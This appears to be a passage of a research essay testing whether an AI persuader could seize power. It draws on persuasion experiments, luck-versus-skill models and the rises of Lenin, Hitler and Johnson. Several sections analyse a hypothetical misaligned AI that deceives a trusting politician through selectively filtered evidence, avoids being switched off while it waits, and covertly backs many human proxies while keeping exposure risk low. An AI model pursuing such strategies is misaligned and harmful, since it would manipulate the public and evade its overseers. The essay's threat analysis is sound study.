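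Developers can measure a model's persuasiveness and train to increase it. The researcher Kobi Hackenburg summarised a large experiment in a thread that Mowshowitz reprinted in *AI Companion Piece*. Extra training after a model's initial training raised its persuasive effect by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in scale. Testing persuasion is slower than checking mathematical proofs, which a computer can do alone, because it requires real people who have not yet heard the argument.

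### A persuader for everyone

Most people might be susceptible to some human persuader, even though no single persuader appeals to everyone. A reader of *The Three AI Pills* argues that an AI system combining the abilities of the best salespeople, politicians and cult leaders could therefore persuade most people, even if it were no better than any of them at their own style.

The number of people the system could reach depends on how much those persuaders' audiences overlap. Suppose ten persuaders can each win over 10 per cent of the population. If they all appeal to the same people, a system that can imitate all ten still reaches only 10 per cent. If their appeals are independent, the system can reach about 65 per cent, because about 35 per cent of people (0.9¹⁰) would not be won over by any of the ten. It can reach everyone only if the audiences don't overlap at all.

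The system also has to recognise which style suits each listener. In the case with no overlap, choosing a style at random would win over only 10 per cent of listeners, the same share as one human persuader. The system could try the styles one after another, but a listener who has just heard a sales pitch may not trust a sincere, friendly appeal straight afterwards.

Personalising a message may make it less persuasive if the system misjudges the recipient. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that charity appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both of its studies, while correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one. If a generic appeal persuaded 20 people in a hundred, a well-matched one 30 and a badly matched one 10, the system would have to choose correctly more than half the time for personalised appeals to persuade more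 people than generic ones.

Studies disagree about how much tailoring helps. Hackenburg's experiment found that personalisation added less than one percentage point, and *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes it as ineffective in a study of 77,000 people. But *Tailored to you* (2026) describes experiments by Matz and colleagues in which matching messages to people's psychological profiles affected how much they were willing to pay or donate. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reports that GPT-4 became significantly more persuasive when it had demographic information about the other person. Changing the AI's manner seems to have less effect. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews charity conversations in which changes in emotional language and apparent personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations.

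These results could mean that most people respond to much the same things, so a good general persuader loses little by ignoring individual differences. They could also mean that age, sex and party are poor clues to what would persuade a particular person. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) contrasts political messages based on such profiles with AI conversations fitted to each person's context. The messages did no better than untargeted ones, while the conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent for two months. The topics differ too much for a clean comparison, but an AI that can ask people why they believe something may not need to guess what would persuade them from their age, sex or party.

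Some styles would be hard to copy even if the AI knew whom to use them on. Daryl Davis, a Black musician, persuaded members of the Ku Klux Klan to leave it. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that he did this partly by creating a conflict between what they believed and what they experienced. A chatbot saying the same things would not have the same effect, because the Klansmen's beliefs were about people like Davis. Manson, according to the same commenter, used drugs and power games as well as words. An AI could recruit people to meet targets in person or supply drugs, but it would first have to persuade those people to help.

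### Trust instead of salesmanship

An AI might not need a special style of persuasion if people already had good reason to believe it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that it is misleading to picture such an AI as a salesman. It describes a hypothetical politician whose AI has given excellent advice for months, including a warning about a bill that the politician ignored at a cost of $40 million. The AI then falsely reports that a longtime adviser is disloyal. The chief of staff has noticed something odd about the adviser, and a think-tank report and a flood of emails also support the claim, but all of this evidence came from the AI or passed through it. The politician has no reason to treat this claim differently from the earlier surprising claims that turned out to be true.

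This is also a reply to Patel, who argued that power comes more from authority and trust than from cleverness. The essay argues that a very capable AI would gain both just by being useful, and anyone who refused to rely on it would fall behind those who relied on it. It could mislead people without lying outright, by showing them only some of the evidence. According to the essay, though, such an AI might convince people of something slightly crazy, but not that 1 + 1 = 3.

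The essay also considers whether a rival AI would expose the deception. This might work, but only if the rival were disposed and able to reveal the truth, and the politician knew which of the two to believe. The essay is convincing about claims that are hard to check and that fit what the listener already half suspects. Steering most of humanity would take a great many such claims, aimed at people who use different systems and talk to one another, and each claim that failed in public would reduce the trust the others depended on. Hackenburg also found that making models more persuasive made them less accurate. If that remains true, a model trained heavily for persuasion would be a worse adviser and would have more trouble earning this kind of trust.

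### Making luck matter less

The AI in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* may have to wait for an opportunity, because even a superb persuader might live in a decade when nobody wants a revolution. In January 1917, Lenin told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. The tsar fell within two months. Lenin had not foreseen this opportunity, but he had spent years preparing for one. An AI doesn't age while it waits, and the essay predicts that AI itself will cause crises, such as mass unemployment.

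But AI companies often replace their models, so an AI that planned to wait would have to avoid being switched off or rely on its successors to want the same thing. It would also have rivals waiting for the same chance. Patience explains how a persuader gets that chance, but not why it beats the others. Several other Russian parties had also been preparing for the end of the tsar's rule, and most of them lost.

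An impatient persuader could instead try to destabilise a society, as the German government did in 1917 when it let Lenin cross Germany by train, hoping he would weaken its Russian enemy. The plan worked. Lenin took power that November and made peace the following March. But by the end of 1918 the German emperor had fallen, and Lenin's government was encouraging revolution in Germany. Germany had helped create a crisis and chosen a highly effective person to exploit it, but it could not control what he did next. The essay suggests that AI surveillance would help future dictators keep their subordinates in line. An AI could presumably use the same tools on a human proxy, though it would first need some power over the proxy.

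The essay also argues that dictators succeeded partly because they were trying to, since the conscious, ruthless pursuit of national power is rare in the population but much more common among dictators. This is probably evidence that trying helps, but trying can be necessary for success without being a skill, just as buying a ticket is necessary for winning a lottery. The essay accepts that most people with such ambitions fail. To show that skill matters, we would need to find that those who succeeded were better at pursuing power than those who failed.

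Its answer to those failures is the portfolio argument. An AI could support many human proxies at once and give more help to those who made progress, as an investor backs several startups and expects most to fail. The proxies would not all have to be brilliant. One commenter imagines a likeable AI of modest intelligence that brings together talented people who otherwise would not have met or trusted one another.

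But extra attempts help much less if they all fail together. A long economic boom would hurt the chances of every would-be revolutionary in the country, and the police might discover the whole network by catching one of them. The proxies might also become rivals, since only one of them could become dictator.

The AI would also need to know which proxies to keep supporting. In 1924 Hitler was in prison after a failed coup, and four years later his party won less than 3 per cent of the national vote. Lenin spent 1916 in exile in Switzerland with little influence on events in Russia. A backer who shifted support to whoever was making progress would probably have dropped both.

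## What a few great successes reveal about skill

In 1916, few people would have picked Lenin out from the other Russian exiles. He stands out today because he won, and historians have studied his life far more closely than the lives of the exiles who lost. This creates a selection effect, a distortion that comes from studying only the successes. If every successful revolutionary was determined, ruthless and good with words, those traits may explain the success, but thousands of forgotten failures may have had them too. People's intuitions about luck make the problem worse. *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments* (Hong and Henrich, 2026) found in experiments that people give skill and effort too much credit for success and chance too little.

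### How often the winner is skilled

Suppose that 10,000 agitators want to take power and that 100 of them are skilled. A skilled agitator has a 1 in 200 chance of succeeding, and an unskilled one has a 1 in 10,000 chance. In this invented example, skill makes success fifty times as likely.

| Agitators | Number | Chance of success for each | Winners on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 100 | 1 in 200 | 0.50 |
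| Unskilled | 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 |
| All | 10,000 | | 1.49 |

Only about a third of the winners are skilled (0.50 ÷ 1.49, or 34 per cent), because the unskilled outnumber the skilled by 99 to 1. Winning is still evidence of skill, since it raises the chance that an agitator is skilled from 1 per cent to 34 per cent. But a biographer who assumed that a winner was a genius would be wrong about two times out of three. Even skilled agitators fail 99.5 per cent of the time.

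The chance that a winner is skilled is different from the chance that a skilled person will win. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) points out that how much a success reveals about ability depends on the ratio between skilled and unskilled people's chances of success, not the difference between them. If the unskilled agitators had only a 1 in 200,000 chance, the skilled would be 1,000 times as likely to succeed, and about 91 per cent of winners would be skilled. But a skilled agitator's chance would still be only 1 in 200. So even proof that Lenin and Hitler were extraordinarily skilled would not show that someone equally skilled could expect to succeed. For that, we would need to know how many equally skilled people failed.

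Gietelink Oldenziel points out that nobody has taken over two very different countries. On the same numbers, a winner from the table who started again from nothing in a second country would have about a 1 in 570 chance of another success. We should therefore expect no second takeovers even if political talent is real and very valuable. A second takeover would be strong evidence of skill, raising the chance that the winner was skilled from 34 to 96 per cent.

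Lenin and Hitler also announced their plans years in advance, but this may not show foresight. Denrell and Fang (2010) show in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Someone who constantly predicts extreme events will usually be wrong, but will correctly predict more of them than a careful forecaster who rarely predicts any. If all 10,000 agitators publish manifestos promising to take power, every winner will have predicted the result.

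### When the biggest winners are not the ablest

Luck is another reason not to read Scott Alexander's ranking of leaders as a ranking of ability. *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) describes a model in which, at the very top, more success is no longer a sign of more ability. Results in the model depend on ability and on how strongly each success contributes to the next, and the strength of that effect varies more from person to person than ability does.

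The Doctor Will See You Now, a health website, describes a simulation in which five million players each played 50 rounds. Each success or failure made the same result more likely in the next round. The most skilled players averaged about 40 successes. Players who succeeded in all 50 rounds were less skilled on average.

A simpler game of fifty rounds shows how this can happen. Half the players are able and win a round 80 per cent of the time, and the other half are mediocre and win 50 per cent. For half of each group, the rounds are independent. For everyone else, the first round's result is repeated in the other 49. An able player with independent rounds wins 40 on average and has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of winning all 50. Nearly all perfect scores therefore come from players whose first win was repeated, and only 62 per cent of these players are able (0.8 ÷ 1.3). But practically everyone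 who scores exactly 40 is able, because a mediocre player with independent rounds usually scores about 25. Denrell's explanation is that an extreme score mostly indicates strong rich-get-richer dynamics.

Pop music has a similar pattern. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes an analysis of 8,297 acts in the main US singles chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts with a top-20 hit reached only about 40th to 45th place on average with their next single. Acts that had just reached between 22nd and 30th place had the best prospects for their next single. A huge hit often needs early luck and then word of mouth, as with the worldwide spread of "Gangnam Style" by the Korean performer PSY. Performers cannot count on either happening again.

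Political power is also strongly self-reinforcing. A party that wins a few seats attracts money, reporters and recruits, and a leader who takes over the state also controls the police. How much power a leader eventually gained may therefore reveal little about ability, and some of the most persuasive people in history may have led movements that came second. This makes Hitler's rise weaker evidence of extraordinary talent. It also weakens the sceptics' argument that history has already shown us the best that humans can do, since the best persuader may be someone few people have heard of. Nobody has measured whether self-reinforcement varies more than ability in politics, so the model shows only that the ranking could mislead.

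Recklessness can also put the wrong people at the top. Liu and Tsay describe an earlier model by James March, who studied how organisations learn. In that model, when there are enough competitors, the winner is likely to be the one whose results vary most, even if those results are worse on average. For example, suppose cautious politicians score 60 on average with a standard deviation of 10, while reckless ones score 50 with a standard deviation of 20. If taking over the state requires a score of 100, a reckless politician is nearly 200 times as likely to reach it. When Hitler attempted a coup in Munich in 1923, the police shot dead the man marching arm in arm with him. A slightly different shot would have killed Hitler, and he would be remembered as a failed agitator.

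Luck can decide a contest even when skill matters a great deal, because unskilled people drop out early. March argued that each round of selection leaves a more skilled group whose members differ less from one another, so chance increasingly decides between them. He found that the chances of promotion or dismissal hardly varied between individual school superintendents in Wisconsin. The last few contenders for control of a country may also have nearly equal chances, but this would not mean that an average person could have been one of them. We can also infer little from this about a machine far more able than any of them, because its advantage over them would be large.

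Lenin and Hitler both failed badly before they succeeded, which may be better evidence of ability than an unbroken run of success. In one of Denrell and colleagues' examples, half of all people are able. Able people succeed on their first attempt 60 per cent of the time and the less able 40 per cent. After a failure, the able succeed 50 per cent of the time and the less able only 20 per cent. Of the people who fail and then succeed, 62.5 per cent are able, almost the same as among those who succeed twice (64 per cent). If the less able succeeded only 5 per cent of the time after a failure, 87 per cent of the people who failed and then succeeded would be able. Real careers sometimes fit this pattern. Canadian hockey players who reached the National Hockey League after the junior league had passed them over scored more points and earned more than those it had selected.

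A recovery is impressive only if less able people would rarely have managed it. If the First World War would have brought some radical party to power in Russia anyway, or the depression of the 1930s would have helped almost any extreme party in Germany, then Lenin's and Hitler's recoveries are much weaker evidence of skill.

### Making many attempts

The portfolio argument in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* is that an AI might not need to know which agitators were skilled if it could support enough of them. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If skilled agitators each have a 1 in 200 chance, 139 attempts give an even chance of at least one success and 598 give a 95 per cent chance. If the AI's help doubled each agitator's chance, it would need only 69 and 299 attempts. With unskilled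 agitators, who each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, it would need almost 30,000 attempts to reach 95 per cent.

Investors already make money this way. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 0.5 per cent of startups funded by the investment firm Y Combinator account for more than two-thirds of the total market value. An investor who backs all the startups does not have to know in advance which will succeed.

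Making many attempts helps much less when they can all fail together. Suppose attempts can succeed only during a crisis, a crisis occurs in one period in ten, and each attempt during a crisis has a 1 in 20 chance. The average chance per attempt is still 1 in 200. But 139 attempts in the same period have only a 10 per cent chance of producing a success, instead of 50 per cent, because nine times out of ten there is no crisis and they all fail. Extra attempts in that period can't raise the chance above 10 per cent.

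Waiting helps much more. If the periods are independent, last five years each, and the AI has enough agitators ready in every one, it has about a 52 per cent chance of success over seven periods, or 35 years (1 − 0.9⁷). To reach 95 per cent, it would need 29 periods, or 145 years. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* claims that a smarter persuader needs less luck. In this example, more intelligence would help the AI make better use of a crisis, but it would not make crises more frequent unless the AI could also cause them. If it could double their frequency to one period in five, it would need 14 periods to reach 95 per cent.

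The AI could also try in many countries at once, which would save time if their crises were independent, but often they aren't. Between 1917 and 1922, the First World War and its aftermath ended the rule of the Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman dynasties. A persuader waiting in all four empires would have had few opportunities for many years, then four close together.

Exposure is a different problem because it can end the whole project. Suppose the AI makes repeated attempts, each of which succeeds with probability *s*, becomes public with probability *e*, and otherwise fails quietly. If one exposed attempt alerts everyone and stops all further attempts, the AI's chance of ever succeeding is *s*/(*s* + *e*), even if it is willing to make unlimited attempts. With a 1 in 200 chance of success and a 1 in 100 chance of exposure per attempt, it eventually succeeds a third of the time.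 If the chance of exposure rises to 1 in 20 and the chance of success stays the same, that falls to 9 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of eventual success, it would have to keep the risk of exposure below about 1 in 3,800 per attempt.

Exposure does not always have such a drastic effect. Hitler's coup failed in public, and his trial for treason gave him a national audience. But if investigators found that an AI was secretly supporting one agitator, they would have reason to look for others it supported. The AI could give its agitators different methods and keep them ignorant of one another, but this would make it harder to apply lessons from one attempt to the next.

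### Whether professionals know what persuades

In the table of agitators, it is only an assumption that some people are skilled. Takeovers are too rare to test that assumption, but election campaigns try to persuade people all the time. If professional campaigners are good at persuasion, they should at least know which messages work.

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested this with 172 written messages that campaigners and advocacy groups had already used. The messages covered 21 political issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. The researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read messages on three issues or none, then asked for their opinions. This gave them 67,215 observations for estimating how well each message worked. They also asked 1,524 political practitioners and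 21,247 members of the public to predict the results.

Both groups did barely better than chance. Members of the public overestimated the messages' effects, but once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners were not meaningfully better at predicting. Experience and expertise in an issue did not help either. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 91 per cent of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages, so most were making predictions about their own line of work.

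The task may have hidden some of the professionals' skill, however. Campaigners had chosen all the messages, so the worst ideas were probably missing, and messages of similar quality are hard to rank. Professionals might easily beat the public at writing a message from scratch. They might also do better in person, where they can watch a listener's face and change the subject.

Experts do predict better than the public in some other areas. *Politicizing mask-wearing* describes a study in which 1,034 people forecast the effects of seven messages encouraging Americans to wear masks. Academics and behavioural-science practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, though all the groups expected larger effects than the messages had. Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026) found in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* that 127 economists predicted the results of an education-policy experiment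 far more accurately than 6,200 German households did. Political messages may be unusually hard to judge, or campaigners may rarely find out which of their messages worked, because even a winning campaign usually can't tell which leaflets helped, if any.

Real campaigns also have trouble changing votes. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. The experiments compared voters a campaign had contacted by post, by phone or at the door with similar voters it had left alone. In US general elections, the average effect on vote choice was zero. Kalla and Broockman had less evidence on television and online advertising, but their best guess for those was also zero.

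Opponents did not simply cancel out the campaigns' work, because most experiments assigned individual voters at random, and a rival campaign could not have answered only the voters who received a message without knowing who they were. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that most voters close to an election already know each candidate's party and have heard the arguments they care about. Contact made months earlier often changed people's answers at first, but the effect faded before election day. Campaigns also persuaded people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow their party.

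These results are evidence against the idea that skilled campaigners can move an electorate whenever they like. But a leader who stands for something new, or creates a new party, does more than contact voters. Kalla and Broockman did not test the effects of a candidate's qualities, positions or overall message, which may matter most in the rise of a new movement.

### Testing instead of intuition

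One exception in those experiments involved Working America, which sends canvassers to people's doors. Early in the campaign, it ran large experiments to find out which kinds of voters it could persuade, and then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman (2017) reported in a short brief that, in one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters from polls, past experience and intuition. The method was expensive and found persuadable groups only in some elections. But where it worked, the canvassers did not need unusual skill at judging whom to approach.

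*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) found that the same approach could also help in advertising. The study analysed 146 experiments with 617 video advertisements, which 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns had tested on about half a million people in 2018 and 2020. Participants watched either a campaign advertisement or an unrelated public-service video, on a subject such as smoking, and then said how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The archive included every experiment of this kind that one testing company had run, so campaigns could not leave out the advertisements that failed.

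The average advertisement moved voting intentions by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the less prominent races of 2020, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The standard deviation of the advertisements' true effects was about half the average effect. So the differences were small in absolute terms, but one advertisement could easily be 50 per cent more effective than another.

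Hewitt and colleagues then checked whether popular theories of persuasion could predict which advertisements would do best. Their assistants recorded whether each one was positive or negative, aimed to make people angry or enthusiastic, presented new facts, or used ordinary people as speakers, among other features. Only one of 39 comparisons showed a feature having a consistent and statistically significant effect across the types of election in which it was tested. Pushier advertisements made viewers like the candidate more but did not reliably change how they intended to vote. Features that worked in 2018 often did not work in 2020.

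A campaign can still find its better advertisements by testing them. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a typical US Senate race and found that a campaign should spend about 10 to 13 per cent of its media budget on making and testing different versions. They assumed that the differences between advertisements measured in surveys would shrink in the real world in proportion to the average effect. The gain from testing would be smaller if real viewers respond to different things than survey participants do.

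In some ways, this suggests better prospects for an AI than evidence of rare human genius would. An AI that could produce many messages, test them easily and keep the best would not need to copy the instincts of a great orator.

However, the benefits of testing more versions diminish quickly. If the advertisements' effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation half the size of the average, and the tests are perfectly accurate, the best of five will be about 1.6 times as effective as the average one. The best of a hundred will be about 2.3 times as effective, and the best of a thousand only 2.6 times. An AI would have to write much better or more varied messages to go far beyond that. It would also have to keep testing, since people's responses change from one election to the next. And it can't test a revolution beforehand as it can a slogan, because it would need many countries to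 try it on.

### Lyndon Johnson's many wins

Lyndon Johnson's career is a better test of repeatable skill than a single revolution. As Democratic leader in the Senate, he repeatedly had to build majorities from mostly the same people, and he soon learned whether he had succeeded. Even a modest advantage shows up under these conditions. Suppose that one leader in a hundred is gifted and wins 70 per cent of difficult votes, while the others win 50 per cent. A single win raises the chance that a leader is gifted from 1 per cent to only 1.4 per cent, but twenty wins in a row raise it to 89 per cent.

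Each of Johnson's wins made the next more likely, because it left him with more favours to call in and made senators more reluctant to oppose him. People also chose him as an example because he succeeded, and few biographers would spend decades on a forgettable Senate leader. Still, the contrast with the two leaders before him makes luck alone a poor explanation.

His skill did not reliably carry over to voters. He lost his first Senate race in 1941 by about 1,300 votes, and won the Democratic nomination in 1948 by only 87, probably with the help of fraudulent ballots. In 1960 he lost the presidential nomination to John F. Kennedy, and he became president three years later because an assassin killed Kennedy. Johnson won the 1964 election with 61 per cent of the vote. He had decided not to run again by March 1968, when the public was turning against the Vietnam War and rivals in his own party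 were challenging him.

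## How much of Hitler's rise was persuasion

Unlike Lyndon Johnson, who was better at bargaining with senators than at winning over voters, Adolf Hitler has a reputation for turning halls full of strangers into followers. People on both sides of the argument about AI persuasion cite him, and historians and economists have studied his rise closely enough to test some of their claims.

### From a back room to the chancellery

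Persuasion explains a good deal about the beginning of Hitler's career and much less about the end of his climb.

| Period | What happened | What it mostly depended on |
|---|---|---|
| 1919–1923 | A party of a few dozen people grew to about 55,000, mostly in Bavaria | Hitler's speaking, in a country shaken by defeat and inflation |
| November 1923 | His coup in Munich failed | Violence, and the chance that he survived it |
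| 1924–1928 | He left prison early and relaunched the party, which won 2.6 per cent of the vote in 1928 | Lenient authorities |
| 1930–July 1932 | The party won 18.3 per cent, then 37.3 per cent | The Depression, and campaigning that drew in its victims |
| January 1933 | President Hindenburg made him chancellor | Elite bargaining and chance |
| February–July 1933 | The party won 43.9 per cent in March, and by the summer had outlawed all the others | Violence and control of the state |

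Scott Alexander writes that Hitler joined a party of 55 people and ruled Germany about ten years later. He is roughly right about the party's size, which was certainly tiny. The 55 probably comes from Hitler's membership number, 555, on a list that began at 501 to make the party look bigger. The list was alphabetical and dates from some months after he joined, so it doesn't give the exact size. Hitler's rise took more than thirteen years from September 1919, longer than Alexander suggests. Alexander also calls him working-class, though his father was a customs official. The historian Ian Kershaw (1985), in *The Hitler Myth*, notes that humble origins were part of the image Hitler presented to the public.

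According to Alexander, early Nazi leaders found it creepy how quickly people came to agree with the new recruit. The best-known story is more ordinary. At Hitler's first party meeting, Anton Drexler, a co-founder of the party, heard him argue down another visitor and reportedly remarked that the man had a big mouth and they could use him. But a lecturer had noticed his talent that summer, before he had any reputation, when the army sent him on a political-instruction course and the lecturer saw him holding a group of men spellbound. When Hitler resigned from the party in July 1921, its committee gave him almost unlimited powers to get him back, because it feared losing its main attraction. The committee members had watched him at work and were giving up their own authority, so their decision is good evidence that he had an unusual gift. He also practised, and Kershaw's article shows photographs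 from 1925 in which he mimed gestures to recordings of his own speeches so that he could study the effect.

Alexander's claim that some people who hated Hitler came away from a speech as followers is harder to check. Kershaw quotes a new member who, after hearing Hitler for the first time, wanted only "to win with Adolf Hitler or to die for him". But he adds that many of those who rushed to join after 1930 already believed in the Hitler myth, and that Hitler aroused bitter hatred as well as devotion. People who left a rally disgusted had no reason to write a conversion story, so we can't use these testimonies to estimate how often a speech converted anyone.

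Hitler's persuasion had won him a fairly small following before the Depression. Kershaw estimates that the cult of Hitler appealed to at most a few hundred thousand people before 1930, in a country of more than 60 million. In 1925 Bavaria and many other German states banned him from speaking in public. Bavaria let him speak again in March 1927, but his party won less than 3 per cent of the national vote in May 1928. That result is an imperfect test of his persuasion, because Prussia, where most Germans lived, kept its ban until November 1928. By the next election, in September 1930, about 3 million people were out of work and the party's share had risen sevenfold, an increase probably too large to be explained by Hitler becoming more persuasive alone.

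Alexander anticipates this objection and points out that racism and discontent are common, but there has been only one Hitler. However, few discontented countries have had Germany's combination of 6 million unemployed by early 1932, a deadlocked parliament, and a president who could let a chancellor rule by decree. An equally gifted speaker in a calmer country might never have become famous.

### The last thirty days

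By the end of 1932 Hitler's support was falling. In a passage of *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996) that HistoryNet reprints, the historian Henry Ashby Turner writes that Hitler "had appeared finished" a month before his appointment as chancellor. Gordon Craig's review of the book in The New York Review of Books lists Hitler's troubles. The Nazi party had lost two million votes and 34 seats in November and was short of money. Members resented Hitler's refusal to join any government he did not lead, and Gregor Strasser, who ran the party organisation, resigned on 8 December. The Depression was also beginning to lift.

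Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, rescued Hitler. Papen blamed his fall on the new chancellor, General Kurt von Schleicher, and wanted revenge. On 4 January he met Hitler at a banker's house in Cologne, and they agreed to replace Schleicher's government. Papen then falsely told President Paul von Hindenburg, who appointed chancellors, that Hitler no longer insisted on becoming chancellor.

Schleicher had no majority in parliament and needed Hindenburg to dissolve it before it could vote him out. On 23 January he learned that Hindenburg was unwilling. He could have tried to stay in office by other means, such as a longer parliamentary recess, but he had lost the will to fight. Rumours of a military coup then helped Papen hurry his partners into a deal. Hindenburg swore Hitler in on 30 January, believing that the new chancellor would govern through parliament rather than by emergency decree.

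Manipulation helped make Hitler chancellor, but Papen did most of it, and his main target was President Hindenburg, who was 85 and fond of Papen. Hitler's main contribution was to keep refusing any lesser office, which looked like a blunder in December 1932 but brilliant by February, when he was chancellor. His oratory still mattered indirectly, because it helped win him a third of the voters, and Papen would hardly have courted him without them. Papen also thought he could control Hitler, and told a worried conservative that within two months they would have pushed Hitler into a corner.

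Turner argues that long-term causes made the Third Reich possible but do not explain why it became real. He thinks a more determined Schleicher could have kept Hitler out by setting up a military government, which would have prevented the Holocaust and the Second World War. Craig is sceptical, since nobody can know what the generals would have done under pressure, and they too wanted to overturn the 1919 peace treaty. His doubts concern what a military government would have done, not whether Hitler could have missed the chancellorship. If Hitler had missed it, he might have had another chance, but a recovering economy and a divided party would have made one less likely.

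A well-informed schemer might have foreseen some of this, since the people around Papen knew about his grudge. Schleicher's collapse would have been much harder to predict. He was known as a master of political manoeuvre, most people expected him to be a strong chancellor, and his behaviour has puzzled historians ever since.

### Whether the speeches won votes

Hitler's apparent power over crowds helped start modern research on political campaigns. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) explains that the refugee scholar Paul Lazarsfeld surveyed Ohio voters in 1940 partly because he feared that campaigns could manipulate the public at will. He found that the presidential campaign mainly activated leanings people already had. Selb and Munzert returned to Hitler's case and traced 455 public appearances he made between March 1927 and March 1933, with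 a total attendance of at least 4.5 million.

Hitler chose where to speak, so simply comparing the places he visited with those he didn't would be misleading. He favoured large electorates and, once he began campaigning by aeroplane in 1932, places near an airfield. Selb and Munzert estimated how likely he was to visit each of about 1,000 counties and cities, using its size, earlier Nazi vote, distance from an airfield and other facts. They also allowed for speeches by Joseph Goebbels, the party's second most important speaker. They then matched each visited county with an unvisited one that he had been about equally likely to visit, leaving out close neighbours whose residents might have travelled to hear him.

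For each pair they compared how much the Nazi share of the vote changed from one election to the next, a method called difference-in-differences. If the share rose by 15 points in the visited counties and by 14 in their matches, the estimated effect of the visits is 1 point. The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as the Depression. But nobody assigned Hitler's visits at random, so the estimate relies on the assumption that the Nazi share would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the visits.

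Most of the estimated effects were within 1 per cent of eligible voters either way, and hardly any were distinguishable from zero. Bigger rallies and repeated visits did not work noticeably better. Between the elections of 1930 and July 1932, when the Nazi vote grew most, the estimated effect of a visit was negative. The largest effect was in 1930, when turnout was 2.4 points lower where Hitler had spoken, relative to the change in the matched counties. The lower turnout seems to have hurt the Communists. Selb and Munzert link it to Nazi violence around campaign events, which may have frightened opponents into staying at home.

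The exception was the presidential run-off of April 1932. Hindenburg limited the campaign to six days, during which Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances. IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't The Deciding Factor In Nazi Party Rise* puts Hitler's gain at one to two percentage points in the places where he held rallies. He still lost by about 16 points. In the American field experiments, the effects of early campaign contact had faded by election day. The run-off campaign was so short that effects had almost no time to fade, and Hindenburg did not campaign himself.

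These results are compatible with Hitler having persuaded some of his listeners. An average county had about 41,000 eligible voters. If 4,000 of them attended a rally and one in ten switched to the Nazis, the county's Nazi share would rise by only about 1 point, which could be hard to detect in a single election. The study is much stronger evidence against the idea that a visit from Hitler could win over a whole district.

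A comparison between counties also misses any effect Hitler had on all of them at once, such as votes his fame won even in places he never visited. Selb and Munzert think such effects were limited, because the press was fragmented and the public media were mostly hostile to him. They also couldn't measure his effect on donors, and their samples of party records were too small to show whether people joined just after a speech. Such recruits could have gone on to persuade others. An earlier study by Dieter Ohr found that the Nazi vote grew more in communities in the state of Hesse where the party held local events, though the party may have held them where it already expected to do well. Hitler's greatest persuasive effect may have been on the people who organised such meetings, but no election study has measured that.

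### Radio on both sides

Radio gives a clearer view of mass persuasion, because the same stations campaigned first against the Nazis and then for them. German radio had little political content until 1929, when the government introduced news that favoured its own side and denied airtime to the Nazis and Communists. After Hitler became chancellor, the stations broadcast Nazi propaganda. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared how the vote changed in places with good and poor reception. They predicted signal strength from the transmitters' position and power and the terrain between them and each town, none of which depended on how the residents felt about Hitler.

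Between 1929 and 1932, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could receive the radio, but in March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasting, it grew faster there. A hidden difference between places with good and poor reception might explain one of these results, but to explain both, its effect on the vote would have to reverse just when the broadcasts' political slant did.

Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2 per cent, and 41.0 per cent in March 1933 instead of 43.9 per cent. The 2.9 points that radio added in March 1933 are about a quarter of the party's gain since November 1932. Some of that effect may be due to intimidation, since the Nazis were also closing newspapers and arresting Communists in those weeks, perhaps more thoroughly in places with good reception.

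These effects are large for so short a campaign, but far too small to explain the party's rise from 2.6 to 37.3 per cent. They also contradict Goebbels's claim in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio, since radio was still working against Hitler when he became chancellor.

Adena and colleagues found that once the Nazis were in power, places with more exposure to Nazi radio sent more antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer* and had more Jews deported, mostly after denunciations by ordinary Germans. The effect was strongest where antisemitism had a long history, which they measured partly by whether a town had attacked its Jews during the Black Death in 1348–50. In places with a Jewish community but no such history, the broadcasts reduced both letters and deportations. If the broadcasts had merely signalled that the authorities would tolerate persecution,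 they should not have reduced it anywhere. The researchers conclude that the broadcasts worked at least partly by changing people's minds, in one direction or the other.

### Popularity after the takeover

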